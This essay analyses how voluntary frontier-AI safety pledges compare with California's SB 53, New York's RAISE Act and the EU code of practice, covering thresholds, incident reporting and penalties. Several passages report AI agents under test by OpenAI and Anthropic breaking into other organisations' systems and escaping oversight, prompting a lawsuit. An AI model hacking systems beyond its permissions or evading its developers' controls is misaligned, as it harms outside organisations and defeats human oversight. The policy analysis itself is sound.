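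The Seoul text lets a company revise its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons, so rewriting a framework is not a breach. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for a company with a close rival. Anthropic's own policy could allow it to develop or deploy such a model even though the Seoul commitments forbid it, and nobody has been appointed to resolve the conflict.

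The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under the same verifiable terms. No company can arrange that by itself. Narrower promises have therefore strengthened the case for an international institution, which could give each company evidence that the others had stopped.

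In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Evidently, a detailed framework doesn't guarantee that a company can control its model, even before release.

### What California made compulsory

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest case of a promise becoming law. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

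The law covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reviews it at least once a year.
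- Before releasing a new model, it publishes a report on the model's abilities and limits and the results of its safety assessments.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Every developer covered by the law reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously hurt.
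- It also sets up a way for employees to report risks, and the law protects those who do.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue.

The first duty comes almost directly from Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risks. The second duty resembles the companies' promise in the White House commitments to report what their models can do and where they fail.

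SB 53 goes further than the Seoul commitments by legally requiring a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, as METR quotes the law. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company releases one anyway. It would face criticism under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 the attorney general could also take it to court.

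The law also doesn't tell companies where to set their thresholds, and it contains no general ban on releasing a model that exceeds them. If a company never promised to withhold a model, the state has no such promise to enforce.

This may give companies a reason to promise less. In 2024, breaking a pledge to pause could hurt a company's reputation, but from January 2026 it could also be illegal. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing could easily be a coincidence, since Anthropic also argued from what its competitors were doing, and other companies had started adding conditions earlier. Companies also published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. The law may therefore have led to longer documents with weaker pledges, though nobody has shown that it did.

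The penalty is small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Fines could add up if a court counted many violations.

### Where SB 53 fell short

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was an early test of SB 53, and Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it fell outside the law. This is probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but the agents broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, so whether the break-in qualified was open to argument.

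In August OpenAI asked for an amendment that would require companies to monitor models for this kind of behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 left out the earlier bill's section on outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

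On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI over the July break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim that somebody is endangering the public. He alleged that OpenAI had missed signs that agents were escaping, while it assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

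In its lawsuit, California calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and asks a judge to order changes to the business and make the company give up profits from the disputed practices (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

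If Bonta wins, a public assurance about safety could cost a company much more than a violation of SB 53. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press reports that the lawsuit mentions the White House or Seoul commitments, but the same reasoning could apply to them. A court order would still bind only one company in one state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. They will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an oversight office inside its financial regulator to read what the companies send.

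Illinois took the same general approach in SB 315. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe both states' frameworks as inspired by SB 53. The reasoning is that companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. Singer and colleagues argue that this helps with the problem of timing, since rules may be bad if written too early and may not help if written too late. They also think California needs better information about serious incidents and more capacity to evaluate models, and they expect further policies to follow.

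Checking compliance is the weak part so far. A state official can read a framework and see whether it covers the required subjects. But the official would need access to the model, or an auditor with access, to know whether the company tested it properly, and SB 53 requires neither.

### The European code of practice

The EU instead started with a law, the AI Act, whose binding duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished the month before, explains how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the code the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

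The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU covers more models. *The EU Code of Practice* explains that developers adopt a safety and security framework, the same type of document as the companies' own policies, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

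Companies have less freedom over the content than they had in Seoul. They must always deal with four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They still define their own risk levels, but these must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model hasn't reached. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Of these rules, this one comes closest to the Seoul promise not to release a dangerous model.

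Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta had made both the White House and Seoul commitments, so it was willing to make a voluntary promise but not one a regulator would use to judge it. It must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

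Mistral has signed the European code but hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. The two may be consistent, since under the code a company can give its framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full. European officials might therefore know a good deal about Mistral's safety work that the public doesn't.

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order a company to withdraw it.

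| | Seoul promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have a framework | 20 signatories | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk |
| From when | February 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who can read it | The public | The public | The AI Office, and the public in part |
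| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company, but they must be measurable and cover four set risks |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes, above the company's own threshold | Only if the company's framework contains one | Under the code, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

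### Did the promises cause these laws?

The European duties did not come from the promises. EU negotiators had agreed on them five months before the Seoul summit, and the European Parliament had added its duties for foundation models before the White House announced the first commitments.

Company practice influenced the code. Its drafters had to specify what managing systemic risk should involve, and by then a dozen companies had published their own approaches. Without those, the EU would still have had a duty to manage systemic risk in its law, but officials would have had to invent more of the details.

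In California, Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a requirement for a written safety plan. That was three months before the Seoul summit, so he can't have taken the idea from there. He could have taken it from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published frameworks in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments also drew on the frameworks of these two companies and Google DeepMind. So the summit spread a practice that a few companies had already started, and legislators could have copied it without the summit.

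The promises may have mattered more for getting SB 53 signed, since 12 companies had already published frameworks and could not credibly claim that publishing one would do them serious harm. Newsom vetoed the bill that would have required audits and banned unreasonably dangerous releases, but he signed SB 53, which mostly required large companies to do what the leading ones already did. This is what one would expect if promises make it easier to pass a law that matches them and harder to pass a stricter one.

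But the industry had fought SB 1047 mainly over its stricter parts, and removing them would have made the second bill easier to sign even without the promises. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the promises also gave legislators an obvious compromise to fall back on. Most likely, the promises supplied much of the bill's wording and were part of the reason it was easier to sign, while the demand for a law came from elsewhere.

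### Why the laws are not global

A legislature can turn a voluntary practice into law without anyone else's permission. No world legislature exists to do this globally, but California and the EU could regulate the main companies on their own, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California and nearly all of them want to sell in Europe.

In theory, a treaty could still make these commitments binding. Its central duty might be a single sentence requiring each state to make its largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it. States wouldn't have to agree on thresholds or admit foreign inspectors, so such a treaty would be much easier to negotiate than an agency with the power to license models.

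One obstacle to a treaty was that the practice never became global. No Chinese signatory had published a framework by late 2025, so a treaty would have required China to impose a practice that its companies had promised but not adopted. In California, by contrast, the leading companies were already complying when SB 53 became law. The White House was also trying to limit state laws like SB 53, so it was unlikely to sponsor an international version.

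Foreign countries get some benefit from the national laws. Anyone in Nairobi can read a framework that California forced a company to publish, and a company that improves its tests to satisfy the EU will probably use the same tests for models it sells elsewhere. But incident reports go to a Californian emergency office, and model reports go to the EU's AI Office. Other governments have no right to see either, and if a model causes harm in their countries, they can't ask California's attorney general to act on their behalf.

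SB 53 does contain one opening for international rules. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If an international body wrote a standard for testing frontier models, companies in California would have to explain publicly how they used it, even if the United States had signed no treaty.
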